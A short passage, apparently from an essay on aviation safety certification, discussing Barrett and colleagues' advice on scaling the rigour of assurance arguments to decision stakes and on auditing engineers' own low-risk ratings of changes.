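Barrett and colleagues similarly expect arguments to be more detailed, and understanding to be better justified, as the consequences of a decision become more serious. They also recommend using the statement of understanding throughout a project rather than as a sign-off at the end. A head of certification can then discover a gap six months before the flight, when there is time to fill it, instead of the day before, when there will be pressure to call it harmless.

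The weak point in any such scale is that someone has to choose the level. An engineer who no longer understands the autopilot may describe a new sensor as "the same design" because she doesn't know that it shares a heater circuit with the other sensor. The evaluator should therefore test a random sample of the changes rated low-risk at the next level up, and retest people after a run of small changes as it would after one large change.
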